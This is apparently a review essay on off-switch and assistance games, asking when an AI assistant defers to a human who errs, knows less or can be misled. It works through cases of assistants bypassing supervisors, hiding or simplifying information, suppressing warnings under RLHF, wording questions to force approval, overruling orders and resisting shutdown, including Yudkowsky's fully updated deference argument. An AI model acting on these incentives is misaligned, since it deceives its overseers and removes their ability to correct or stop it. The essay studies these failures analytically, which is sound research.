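The formula assumes that the human's reliability doesn't vary among the good actions or among the bad ones, so Wängberg and colleagues aren't quite right to claim that the five numbers are enough for any human policy that depends on U. Suppose a good action is equally likely to be worth 1 or 19, and she refuses half of those worth 1 but none worth 19. Deferring on a good action is then worth 9.75, but the formula multiplies her average approval rate of 0.75 by the average value of 10 and gives 7.5.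 It therefore underestimates the value of deferring to people who make most of their mistakes on small matters, as a noisily rational human does. The formula is exact in the running example, which has one good value and one bad one.

### Small defects together

A real supervisor is likely to be sometimes absent and sometimes wrong. Suppose she answers 80% of the time, gets 10% of those answers wrong, and the assistant stays idle when she doesn't answer. Deferring is then worth 0.8 × (8 − 12 × 0.1) = 5.44, and Δ falls from 4 to 1.44.

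The less often she answers, the fewer mistakes the assistant can tolerate. Her error rate has to be below a quarter with an availability of 0.8, and below a ninth with 0.6. If the assistant goes ahead after silence instead, the limit stays at one third regardless of her availability, because her absence leaves the assistant no worse off than if it had acted at once.

Suppose her answer also takes an hour, during which the action's benefits and harms shrink by 10%, and asking her reduces the payoff by 1. Deferring is then worth 0.9 × 5.44 − 1, or about 3.9, so the assistant does better by acting. Any one of the four defects alone would have left Δ at 2.4 or higher. A designer who tests a supervisor's availability, accuracy, speed and workload separately could therefore find each acceptable and still build an assistant that bypasses her.

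### Why an erring human needs an uncertain assistant

Corollary 1 of the off-switch paper showed that an assistant certain of an action's value defers only to a rational human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends this to assistants that learn what the human wants from examples of her choices. The human first sends a message with comparisons, such as that she prefers one recipe to another. The assistant uses these to estimate a utility function, which assigns a value to every option. It then carries out a new option, keeps the status quo or defers.

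In one version of the game, random noise affects the human's judgement of each option, so she errs mainly when the two are close in value, much like the noisily rational human. In another, she makes no random errors but can't tell two options apart if their values differ by less than some limit. Benavoli and colleagues conclude from both versions that if the human's rationality is limited, the assistant will remain under her supervision only if it is uncertain. They prove this for the version with random noise. For the human who can't tell close options apart, their theorem is weaker than the conclusion, because an assistant that is certain has reason to avoid deferring to her only when the options are too close. When she can tell them apart, she chooses correctly, so deferring is as good as the best alternative.

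Uncertainty isn't enough in either version. If the human errs, an unsure assistant still has to compare the expected values, as in Theorem 2.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the assistant learned from 30 noisy comparisons. An assistant that reduced them to a single best estimate of the utility function never deferred. Three others kept a probability distribution over utility functions and sometimes deferred. These three made similar decisions, even though two used rough approximations. Benavoli and colleagues take this as a reason not to build assistants on neural networks that output only point predictions. The simulation confirms the theorem but adds little independent evidence, because the theorem already rules out deferring when the assistant has a single estimate and the human is noisy. It does suggest that an assistant can keep the incentive to defer without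 exact Bayesian calculations.

Some of what looks like error may come from the way people are asked. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a human who judges options by two standards and doesn't always know how to weigh them. Suppose refunding a customer gains 6 in goodwill and loses 4 in cash. A manager who has to say yes or no will grant the refund if she gives goodwill more than 0.4 of the total weight. If that weight varies around 0.5 and sometimes falls below 0.4, she may grant a refund one day and refuse an identical one the next.

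Benavoli and colleagues prove that even if such a person is fully rational, she looks noisily rational to the assistant, with more noise when her two standards conflict. An assistant that is certain of her preferences will therefore bypass her. They fix this by letting her say that she can't compare the options, both in the data from which the assistant learns and in the model of her utility. If she is rational, no other move is then better than deferring by both standards at once. This result is weaker than Theorem 1, because the assistant may also find deferring and acting incomparable, in which case it has no positive reason to prefer deferring.

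### Learning from an answer without obeying it

Neth challenges the argument for deferring in two ways. First, an assistant may not value learning what the human prefers, because the premises of Good's theorem on the value of information may not hold. Second, even if they all hold and the assistant does value learning, it may not be certain that her answer will reveal her actual preferences.

Neth doubts that AI systems will maximise expected utility and that they will be certain of conditionalizing. Both doubts belong to the first challenge, and he also defends the second in *Rational Aversion to Information*. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2015) show that Good's theorem also doesn't extend to agents with imprecise probabilities, who might put the chance of rain between 30% and 60% without settling on a number. Neth thinks designers could want such agents where the evidence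 is too thin for exact probabilities. The assistant's proposal might also change what the human wants, in which case making the observation would change the situation.

Most of this applies to an assistant that asks and then decides for itself. An assistant that defers doesn't need to update its beliefs, because the human's decision takes effect directly. If she is rational, deferring gives the same result as acting when U is positive and as switching off when U is negative, so it is at least as good as either alternative whatever U turns out to be. This argument holds for an assistant that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, or has only imprecise probabilities, as well as for one that maximises expected utility. Neth grants part of this in a footnote, where he writes that if the human's decision takes effect automatically, the assistant's reason for refusing to defer would be that her signal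 might mislead it.

If she can make mistakes, deferring no longer has this advantage, and the assistant's attitude to risk matters again. In the running example, an assistant that considered only the worst possible outcome would switch itself off, because deferring to her could end in −20.

Neth's second challenge is harder to answer. He returns to the example of Rob. Rob's belief about the hotel's value to Alice is uniform between −10 and 90, so deferring to a perfect Alice was worth 40.5 and booking without asking was worth 40. Neth calculates that if Alice's answer misleads Rob with probability ε, whether she likes the hotel or not, Rob does better to book without asking when ε is above about 1.2%. The condition for a constant error rate gives the same figure, since b is 40.5, h is 0.5 and 0.5/41 is about 0.012.

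If ε is 2%, deferring is worth slightly less than 40, while listening to Alice and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob will book whatever she says. After a refusal, Bayes' rule makes him 84% sure that she doesn't want the hotel. But the hotel is worth 45 to her on average if she wants it and only −5 if she doesn't, so booking is still worth about 2.8 in expectation, and he overrules her. Rob satisfies every assumption of Good's theorem, but the theorem doesn't ensure that he will respect Alice's refusal.

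The limit of 1.2% is so low partly because Alice is as likely to mislead Rob about a hotel she would love as about one she would barely notice. If she were noisily rational, Rob should defer to her for β up to about 6.6, at which point nearly 8% of her answers would be wrong. But Neth has in mind that Rob might mishear Alice, or that she might lie or deceive herself about what she wants, and these errors don't obviously become less likely as the stakes rise. For one of their models, Benavoli and colleagues prove that the human always does best to send an honest message, because the assistant is working for her. She therefore has no rational motive to lie in that game, but the assistant could still mishear her, and she could still deceive herself.

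Neth doubts that designers could feasibly avoid this problem by making the assistant ignore the possibility of misleading answers. Many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, require an accurate picture of human psychology, and an assistant that assumed people never mislead anyone would do badly at them.

Another reply is that an assistant should sometimes overrule a mistaken person, as the toddler's car does. Neth agrees that this can be rational given the assistant's beliefs, but those beliefs may be wrong. Part of the appeal of the off-switch game was that designers wouldn't have to specify human preferences correctly, because the assistant would defer anyway. If the human is fallible, designers have to get the assistant's initial beliefs right instead, which may be just as hard.

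The running example supports him. Suppose the evidence warrants 80% confidence that the action is good, but the assistant is 99% confident. With a perfect human it still defers, so its overconfidence does no damage. With a human who errs 5% of the time, it calculates that acting is worth 9.7 and deferring 9.4, so it acts. At the warranted 80% confidence, acting is worth 4 and deferring 7.4.

Neth argues that even if assistants defer in nearly all cases, a single irreversible exception could be catastrophic. He borrows an example from Stuart Russell in which an assistant stops climate change by a method that permanently turns the sky orange. He also sees no good reason to expect exceptions to be rare, since people often send misleading signals about what they want.

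Neth ends with a dilemma for anyone who hopes to prove that AI systems will be beneficial. Strong assumptions about the assistant and the human allow interesting proofs but may not hold for many real systems, while weak assumptions cover more systems but allow us to prove little. The inequality for ε is a compromise of sorts, because it guarantees deference to a fallible human as long as her error rate stays below a known limit. But that limit depends on the assistant's beliefs about each action, and for any error rate above zero, an assistant that is confident enough will stop deferring.

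## The human who knows less than the assistant or can be misled

A human who answers at once and never makes a careless mistake can still decide badly if she doesn't see what the assistant sees. In the previous section's models of error, her permission depends on U, the action's true value. But a real supervisor knows only part of what determines U, and the assistant may control what she sees. As before, the calculations with the running example are not published results.

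The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game of Garber and colleagues starts with a random state S, which contains everything that affects the payoff. The human and the assistant each receive an observation that depends on S, and neither sees the other's. The moves are the same as in the original off-switch game. Both players receive u_a(S) if the action happens and u_o(S) if it doesn't. Garber and colleagues look for the optimal policy pair, which is the rule of behaviour for each player that together give the highest expected payoff. They keep the original game's other assumptions, including that the human is rational and that asking the human doesn't itself lower the payoff.

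### The File Deletion Game

In the main example, the human wants to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant's code for the job is equally likely to be legacy code for version 1.0 or modern code for version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. The table gives the payoff from running the code. Not running it has a payoff of 0.

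| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always defers. On version 1.0, the human expects the code to be worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she allows it. The expected payoff over all four states is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The optimal assistant runs legacy code without asking and defers to the human when the code is modern. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and allows on version 2.0, but the payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, higher than under any other pair of policies.

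The assistant bypasses her because her rule is backwards for legacy code. She refuses the action on version 1.0, where it is worth 3, and allows it on version 2.0, where it is worth −1. If the code is legacy, deferring to her is worth −0.5 and acting is worth 1, so Δ = −1.5. Deferring to a coin toss would be worth 0.5. If the code is modern, her rule is right in both cases, and Δ = 2.5. The covariance between her permission and the action's value is −1 for legacy code and 2.5 for modern code. A random human has a covariance of zero, so for legacy code she is a worse guide than a random human, even though she is perfectly rational.

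If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would make the right choice in every state. The payoff would be 2, and the assistant could defer every time.

Garber and colleagues argue that people may have reason to mind being bypassed even when it raises the payoff, because a payoff function may not capture everything they care about. A designer might therefore accept a lower payoff in return for more deference. The assistant's calculation also depends on its table of payoffs being correct, and a human whom it doesn't ask has no chance to point out a wrong entry.

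### When more information means less deference

Deferring loses nothing if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. Garber and colleagues call the assistant's observation redundant if it reveals nothing about the state that the human's observation doesn't. In that case, some optimal policy pair has the assistant always defer. Conversely, if the human's observation is redundant, some optimal pair has the assistant never defer. The better-informed player can decide alone, because the other could not correct any of its mistakes. This is true even if neither player knows the full state. Theorem 1 of the original off-switch game is a special case, because the human knows U and the assistant knows nothing that she doesn't.

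An assistant does not always defer more as the human learns more. Garber and colleagues show this with a variant of the File Deletion Game that has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two equally likely types of code.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version number, she refuses on 1.0 and 1.1 and allows on 2.0. The assistant always defers, and the expected payoff is 1.

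If she sees the whole number, she still refuses on 1.0, but she now allows the code on 1.1, where it is worth 0.5 on average. This improves her decisions about code B but worsens her decisions about code A, which does harm on 1.1 and would help on 1.0. For code A, the value of deferring falls from 1 to 1/3, while acting is worth 2/3. The assistant therefore runs code A without asking, and the payoff rises to 4/3. The human's new knowledge makes the pair better off, but part of the gain comes from the assistant asking her less.

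An assistant can also defer less when it knows less. In another example, an assistant offers to fix the bugs in a programmer's code. If there are few, some or many bugs, the fix is worth 2, 3 or 4 to a novice and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert. The programmer knows only her own skill, so a novice allows the fix and an expert refuses it. An assistant that sees how many bugs there are acts alone only if there are many, when even an expert benefits. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", acting is worth 2 on average across the two cases and deferring 1.75, so it acts in both and defers in a third of all cases instead of two thirds.

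Communication can have the same effect if it is limited. In the next table, which adapts an example from Garber and colleagues, all twelve combinations are equally likely. (In the example as they print it, an assistant that always defers can do exactly as well as one that sometimes acts alone. Slightly different payoffs break the tie.)

| | Assistant sees X | Assistant sees Y | Assistant sees Z |
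|---|---|---|---|
| Human sees 1 | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| Human sees 2 | −20 | 10 | −2 |
| Human sees 3 | −20 | −20 | 3 |
| Human sees 4 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the assistant can't send messages, it does best to defer every time. The human then allows the action only when she sees 4, and the expected payoff is 5. If the assistant can attach one of two labels to its request, the labels are most useful for distinguishing X from Y. The human can then also allow the action when she sees 1 and the label means X, or when she sees 2 and the label means Y. No label is left for Z, so the assistant acts without asking when it sees Z, and the expected payoff is about 6.6. If it deferred on Z under the same label as Y, the payoff would be 6.5. With three labels, the assistant can again defer every time, and the payoff rises to about 6.9.

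Adding a small channel for explanations may therefore make the assistant defer less than it would with no channel. Garber and colleagues say they don't know how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

In all these games, the human could in principle learn something from being asked. In the File Deletion Game, she can infer from a request that the code is modern. But finding the optimal pair of policies is computationally hard, and people often don't think about why they were asked a question. Garber and colleagues therefore also study a human who ignores what the request reveals. With this human too, the assistant may defer less when she knows more, and extra knowledge can now also lower the payoff.

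Suppose the human sees one of three equally likely situations, and the assistant sees one of two equally likely types of action. Type A is worth 1, 2 and −4 in the three situations, and type B is worth 1, −3 and −4. If the human can tell all three situations apart, she allows the action only in the first, and the payoff is 1/3. If she can recognise only the third, she allows the action in the other two. The assistant then defers on type A and switches itself off on type B, for a payoff of 1/2. The payoff is higher when she knows less, so the assistant has a reason to keep her from learning to tell the first two situations apart.

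### Why a helpful assistant might hide things

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask when an assistant that shares the human's payoff has reason to limit what she sees. By their definition, an action interferes with her observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the payoff but give her a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if adding random noise to the first can produce the second, but not the reverse.

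Such an assistant often has good reason to be open. Suppose it tries to install software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation succeeds half of the time. The human can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation succeeded and −2 if it failed. Without a log, the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so she doesn't run it. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only after a success, and the expected payoff rises to 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log reveals its failures. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to interfere with the human's observations if it has no private information, meaning that her observations already determine the assistant's.

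An assistant with private information may have to hide something from the human to help her as well as it can. In one example, a human asks for a list of the available versions of a software package and picks one to install. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software but can't tell her, so it removes the incompatible ones from the list. She does best to choose from the remaining versions, and every optimal pair of policies for her and the assistant involves hiding some information from her.

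This seems to contradict the theorem that free information never hurts. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by looking at the assistant's whole policy. A list with gaps is less informative than a full list if the human doesn't know why the gaps are there, but she learns more from it if she knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions. They apply the definition of interference to policies instead of single actions and find that an optimal pair of policies without interference always exists. The assistant also doesn't need to hide anything if it can send her unlimited free messages. They doubt that real communication works this well, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

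An assistant may also interfere in order to learn what the human wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers on a screen, both built for ordinary processing. The assistant will later have to choose between an ordinary machine and one built for graphics, without knowing which she prefers. It can make one of the computers on her screen look like a graphics machine and watch what she picks. If she simply picks her favourite, altering the screen is the assistant's best response. It has no reason to do this if the two can communicate freely in both directions. Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception, because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. But if she takes the screen at face value, the assistant has caused her to believe something false, which most people would call deception.

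Finally, an assistant may simplify information for a human who makes mistakes. Suppose she must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual would tell her which is better and by how much, while a short summary would tell her only which is better. If she is noisily rational with β = 1, she picks the wrong setting 13.5% of the time with the manual and 1.8% of the time with the summary. Her expected payoff is 3.86 with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. The difference is small because her extra mistakes with the manual occur when the better setting is worth only 1.

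Emmons and colleagues also simulated a human choosing one of five products. Each product's value was the sum of two attributes, and the human could see only the first. The assistant could see the second attribute of some products and could hide products from her. When the assistant had no private information, hiding any product lowered the payoff. Hiding became more worthwhile the more the assistant knew. If the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best to hide four of the five products, even when it knew less about them than she did. That left her only one product to choose, so the assistant had made the decision, even though a log of the session would record it as hers.

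### An assistant rewarded for approval

In all of these examples the assistant gains only if the human really ends up better off. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an assistant that gains when the human thinks she is better off. The paper analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of training language models. People compare examples of the assistant's behaviour, an algorithm infers a reward from their choices, and training adjusts the assistant to maximise this reward.

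If a person sees only part of what the assistant did, her choices reflect what she believes happened. Let G be the true value of everything that happened, and let o be the part she saw. The assistant should maximise the average of G, which Lang and colleagues call J. They prove that RLHF instead maximises J_obs, the average of the value she expects after seeing o, when observations have no random noise and the number of comparisons is unlimited.

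In the running example, suppose a warning appears whenever the action is bad, unless the assistant suppresses it. When she sees no warning, the human assigns probability q to the action being bad. She therefore values it at 10 − 30q and allows it if q is below a third.

| | Actual value | Reward for her estimate | Reward if q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave warnings on | 8 | 0.8 × (10 − 30q) | 8 |
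| Suppress warnings | 4 | 10 − 30q | 10 |

An assistant rewarded for the actual value to the human leaves the warnings on, but one rewarded for her estimate of that value suppresses them whenever she would allow an action without a warning. If she trusts the assistant completely, suppressing the warnings raises its reward from 8 to 10 and lowers the actual value to her from 8 to 4.

Moderate suspicion doesn't change this. If q is 0.2, suppressing the warnings still earns a higher reward, 4 instead of 3.2. The incentive disappears only if her belief follows the assistant's actual policy. She would then set q to 0 for an assistant that leaves warnings on and to 0.2 for one that suppresses them, and the rewards would be 8 and 4, the same as the actual values. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs and J are equal whenever the human knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly about it, but they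 call this case unrealistic.

Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF under partial observation produces a policy that isn't truly optimal, that policy must show at least one of two faults compared with a truly optimal policy that RLHF would reject. The first is deceptive inflation, where the assistant increases both its reward and how much people overestimate its work. The suppressed warnings are an example, since they raise the average overestimate from 0 to 6. The second is overjustification, where the assistant gives up real value to stop people from underestimating its work. In one example, an assistant produces a long log that the user would rather not read, to keep her from suspecting that it skipped a step.

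In small simulations, Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that accounted for what the human could see and what she believed. Across four test cases, standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the modified version found it in three. The researchers attribute one of those successes to luck, because in that case even perfect knowledge of her beliefs wasn't enough to determine what she wanted. The modified version also needs an accurate model of the human's beliefs, which nobody has for real users.

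### Questions that settle their own answers

An assistant that asks for permission usually writes the question. Suppose the wording pushes the human towards "yes" and determines her answer with probability m, while otherwise she decides perfectly. In the running example, she then allows every good action and stops a bad one with probability 1 − m, so

Δ = 4(1 − m)

Habitual approval has the same effect, but here the assistant is responsible for that effect. If m is 1, her answer no longer depends on U, so the assistant learns nothing from it and asking has no value.

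The test that Emmons and colleagues apply to what the human sees also applies to what she says. A leading question is less informative than a neutral one, because anyone who had her answer to the neutral question could imitate her answer to the leading one by randomly turning some refusals into approvals. An assistant rewarded by U therefore has no reason to ask such questions if the human never errs, but one rewarded for each approval does, because leading questions raise her approval rate from 80% to 100%.

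Even an assistant rewarded by U may have an incentive to steer a human who makes mistakes. In the previous section, an assistant that was 99% sure its action was right expected 9.7 from acting and 9.4 from deferring to a human who errs 5% of the time. If the designer requires the human's approval but lets the assistant word the question, the assistant can still get 9.7 by wording it so that she always says yes.

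### Evidence that people can be misled

Experiments suggest that AI systems can change people's opinions and decisions through text alone. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a conversation about something else did. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a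 professional fundraiser.

The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive because they supplied more information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted them to human message length and writing speed, the systems made about 12, and their lead over debaters given extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. People's sense that their partner had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false.

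The participants, however, weren't supervising anything and had no duty to catch errors. They gave opinions on political questions, most of which have no correct answer, and the AI systems had instructions to persuade them. The study shows that a long, fluent case can change people's opinions whether or not its claims are true, but it doesn't show how often a supervisor would approve a harmful action. The average effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That is somewhat reassuring about political persuasion, but it would help little in oversight, where an approval takes effect at once. The results with shorter messages suggest that limiting the length of approval requests might help, though nobody has tested this in oversight.

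Other researchers have measured how well people catch mistakes in AI work. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated how far they agreed with an AI system's conclusions about teaching videos. The researchers had planted errors in some of these conclusions. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct conclusions. They caught 51% of the false positives but 40% of the false negatives.

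Suppose a supervisor in the running example stopped 44% of bad actions and refused 10% of good ones. Then Δ = 4 × 0.44 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.96, about a quarter of its value with a perfect human. If the assistant were more than about 90% sure that the action was good, it would do better to act without her. This is only an illustration, because the experts rated conclusions and had no action to stop. The errors they reviewed were also planted, and mistakes that an AI system is trying to hide might be harder to catch.

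People may do worse still if they have only the AI's own account. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read 29 matched pairs of sessions and judged from the text alone whether an AI system had followed instructions about how to do its work. A majority correctly recognised none of the 15 responses that did comply. The volunteers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The study was small and deliberately made the task hard. The volunteers were also too suspicious rather than too trusting, but for an assistant deciding whether to defer, a supervisor who refuses good work is no more useful than one who approves bad work.

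In the File Deletion Game, the assistant can remove its own reason to bypass the human by telling her what it sees. With real people, the result also depends on how they receive the information. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared two aids for people checking AI-generated answers: passages retrieved from the source documents and explanations written by a language model. Both made checking faster than using the documents alone, but the explanations led people to rely more on the answers and made them worse at spotting wrong ones. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate.

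## Repeated dealings: learning about the human and being wrong about her

An assistant that works for the same person for months builds a record of her answers. It can learn from this record what she wants and how often she makes mistakes, and both affect whether it still has reason to defer. As before, the calculations with the running example are not published results.

Suppose the action in the running example comes up every day. Its value is the same each day, either +10 (probability 0.8) or −20 (probability 0.2), and the assistant can learn which only from the human's answers. She always answers, and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. The table shows the assistant's incentive to defer the next time the action comes up, counting only that day's payoff.

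| Her answers so far | Probability that the action is good | Better of acting and switching off | Deferring | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| One approval | 0.97 | 9.2 | 8.7 | −0.5 |
| Two approvals | 0.997 | 9.9 | 9.0 | −0.9 |
| One refusal | 0.31 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Two refusals | 0.05 | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

A single approval removes the assistant's incentive to defer. The assistant is then 97% sure that the action is good, so it expects to lose more from her wrong refusals than it gains from her right ones. An assistant that planned for later days would defer for longer, because another answer could also improve its later choices, but each consistent answer reduces this benefit too. If the human never made mistakes, her first answer would settle whether the action is good, and Δ would be zero from then on.

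### What obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives many orders from the same human. In each round she orders one of several actions, and the robot then decides whether to take that action or another. Each action a has features φ(a), and its value to her is θ·φ(a), the sum of the features weighted by her preferences θ. She knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over it. She is noisily rational, meaning she orders action a with probability proportional to e^(θ·φ(a)/β). The general model is a POMDP, but most of the analysis covers a simpler version in which the robot's actions don't affect later rounds.

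This robot always hears the order before it decides, so it asks but doesn't necessarily defer. Milli and colleagues compare it with a blindly obedient robot, which always defers. They define a robot's obedience as the probability that it follows the order, and its autonomy advantage as

E[value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action]

A blindly obedient robot has an autonomy advantage of zero, so a robot can have a positive one only if it sometimes disobeys.

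Theorem 1 of the paper shows that the best possible robot never does worse, on average, than one that always obeys. The best robot acts on the average of its beliefs about θ, given all the orders so far. It can always follow the order, so it departs from it only if it expects another action to be better. In the running example, if the human is wrong 40% of the time, an obedient assistant gets 3.2 in the first round. An assistant that hears her answer and then decides gets 4, because it goes ahead even when she refuses. Its autonomy advantage is therefore 0.8.

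Theorem 3 shows that the best robot is blindly obedient if and only if the human is rational. If she never makes mistakes, her latest order is the best action under every set of preferences that fits her orders so far, so the robot can't expect to do better by disobeying. If she does make mistakes, the robot eventually learns her preferences well enough to recognise some of those mistakes.

In the long run, the robot can gain more by overruling a human who makes more mistakes. In the running example, an assistant that has learned the action's value gains 12ε a day on average by overruling her errors, where ε is her error rate. That is 1.2 if she is wrong 10% of the time and 4.8 if she is wrong 40% of the time. But the assistant takes longer to learn the value when she is wrong more often, because each of her answers is weaker evidence.

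Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 10 actions, 10 features and β = 2. The robot acted on the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ, meaning the preferences that would make the human's past orders most probable. It got more reward than an obedient robot, and its advantage grew towards the maximum possible as its obedience fell, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. By a rough calculation, such a human gives the best of the ten orders a little less than half of the time, so a robot that knew her preferences would disobey her more often than not.

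### Misjudging her errors and her preferences

These results assume that the robot has the right model of the human. Milli and colleagues tested what happens when the robot has the wrong β, and so misjudges how error-prone she is. The robot that does best with a correct model can then choose badly, because β determines how much weight the robot gives her orders compared with its initial beliefs. If it thinks she is more error-prone than she is, it relies too much on those beliefs.

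A maximum-likelihood robot doesn't have this problem. The probability of each order depends only on the ratio θ/β, so doubling β also doubles the robot's estimate of θ and leaves its ranking of the actions unchanged. But this assumes that her errors follow the noisily rational pattern, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people's errors don't really do so.

The maximum-likelihood robot is also the most willing to obey a first order. With no initial beliefs and only one order to explain, its best explanation is that the human was right, so it follows any first order that would be the best action under some set of preferences. (The proof requires a limit on the size of the estimate, since otherwise no maximum exists.) A robot with initial beliefs may find it more likely that she made a mistake. In the running example, an assistant that was 99% sure the action was good would overrule a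 first refusal from anyone who errs more than 2% of the time, while a maximum-likelihood assistant would accept it from anyone who is right more than half of the time. Obeying first orders protects the human from an overconfident robot, but it would also make the driverless car stop when the toddler tells it to.

Leaving out something the human cares about is a more serious error. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot's model too many features rather than too few.

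A robot whose model is missing features has fewer ways to make sense of an order. Milli and colleagues give an example of three actions described by two features, with values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights on these features make the middle action better than both of the others, so the robot will never follow an order to take it. If the human ordered it because of a third feature, the robot would treat a sensible order as a mistake.

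Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order for an initial period (ten rounds in the simulations). For each order, it also works out whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its first. A maximum-likelihood robot with the right features should nearly always find that it would have obeyed. If the robot finds too often that it would have disobeyed, it concludes that its model is wrong and stays obedient. In simulations, this test improved the results of robots with missing features and didn't harm those of the others.

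The test can miss errors, though. When ten randomly generated actions have nine features each, every action is the best one for some set of preferences, so a robot that lacks just one of the ten features in the simulations would always pass. Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes another failure. A human repeatedly chooses the better of two actions, but the robot's model treats them as the same action. The robot predicts all of her orders correctly during the test, but whenever it carries one out afterwards, it performs the worse action. If the better action were shutting down, the robot would ignore every order to shut down.

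### A shutdown command that changes nothing

Carey's main example shows how a single programming error can remove a robot's reason to follow a shutdown command. A parameter θ, equally likely to be 0 or 1, summarises the human's preferences. The robot can carry out a safe plan or start a risky one, which it can then either finish or stop by shutting down. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error in the robot's reward function, so that the function adds 52θ to the value of the risky plan instead of subtracting it.

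| Outcome | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 1 | 1 |
| Shut down after starting the risky plan | 0 | 0 |
| Finish the risky plan, actual value | 2 | −50 |
| Finish the risky plan, value with the sign error | 2 | 54 |

A robot with the correct reward function has good reason to listen to the human, because the better plan depends on θ. A robot with the sign error rates the risky plan above both the safe plan and shutting down, whether θ is 0 or 1. It is still unsure about her preferences, but nothing it could learn about them would change its choice. If she orders it to shut down, the order seems wrong to it under any preferences it considers possible. It knows that she occasionally picks an action at random, so it concludes that she did so this time and carries on.

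The sign error and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, and the human then loses 50. Even if every other case goes as well as possible, her expected payoff is about −1, whatever orders she gives. If the designers instead program the robot to obey every shutdown command, she can order the safe plan and shut the robot down if it starts the risky one. Her expected payoff is then 0.9, provided the robot can't avoid the button.

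Milli and colleagues' Theorem 1 doesn't apply here because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about θ are correct given the orders it has received. Carey notes that the faulty robot's beliefs are wrong and won't converge to the truth. Wrong initial beliefs could cause the same behaviour as a sign error.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that uncertainty about human preferences won't make a sufficiently capable AI accept shutdown even before it has learned what they are. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out the argument, which has roughly these premises:

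1. The assistant is unsure which of several utility functions is the right one, and people's behaviour is evidence about the answer.
2. If the assistant avoids shutdown, it can collect this evidence and then pursue the right utility function more effectively than people could without it.
3. When no more useful evidence is available, the assistant acts on an average of the remaining possibilities, which is equivalent to having a single fixed goal.
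4. A capable assistant can foresee this, so it already has reason to protect its ability to pursue that goal later.
5. For any initial beliefs that researchers currently know how to specify, the final goal is likely to be far from what people want.

It follows that the assistant will resist shutdown much as it would if its designers had given it the wrong goal from the start.

In Arbital's example, an assistant considers three utility functions and starts to pursue the first. It then sees its programmers reach for the off switch, which rules out the first function and leaves the other two equally likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a compromise between these two is worth 50, while people would achieve 70 without the assistant. The assistant prefers shutting down to the compromise. But if it stayed on and learned which function was right, it could achieve 100. Staying on is better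 if it has more than a 40% chance of learning the answer, even if failing to learn it would mean settling for the compromise.

Designers could try to prevent this by making the assistant believe it can't learn anything more from people. But then it would also have no reason to think that what people do after shutting it down would serve the right utility function, and so no reason to defer to them.

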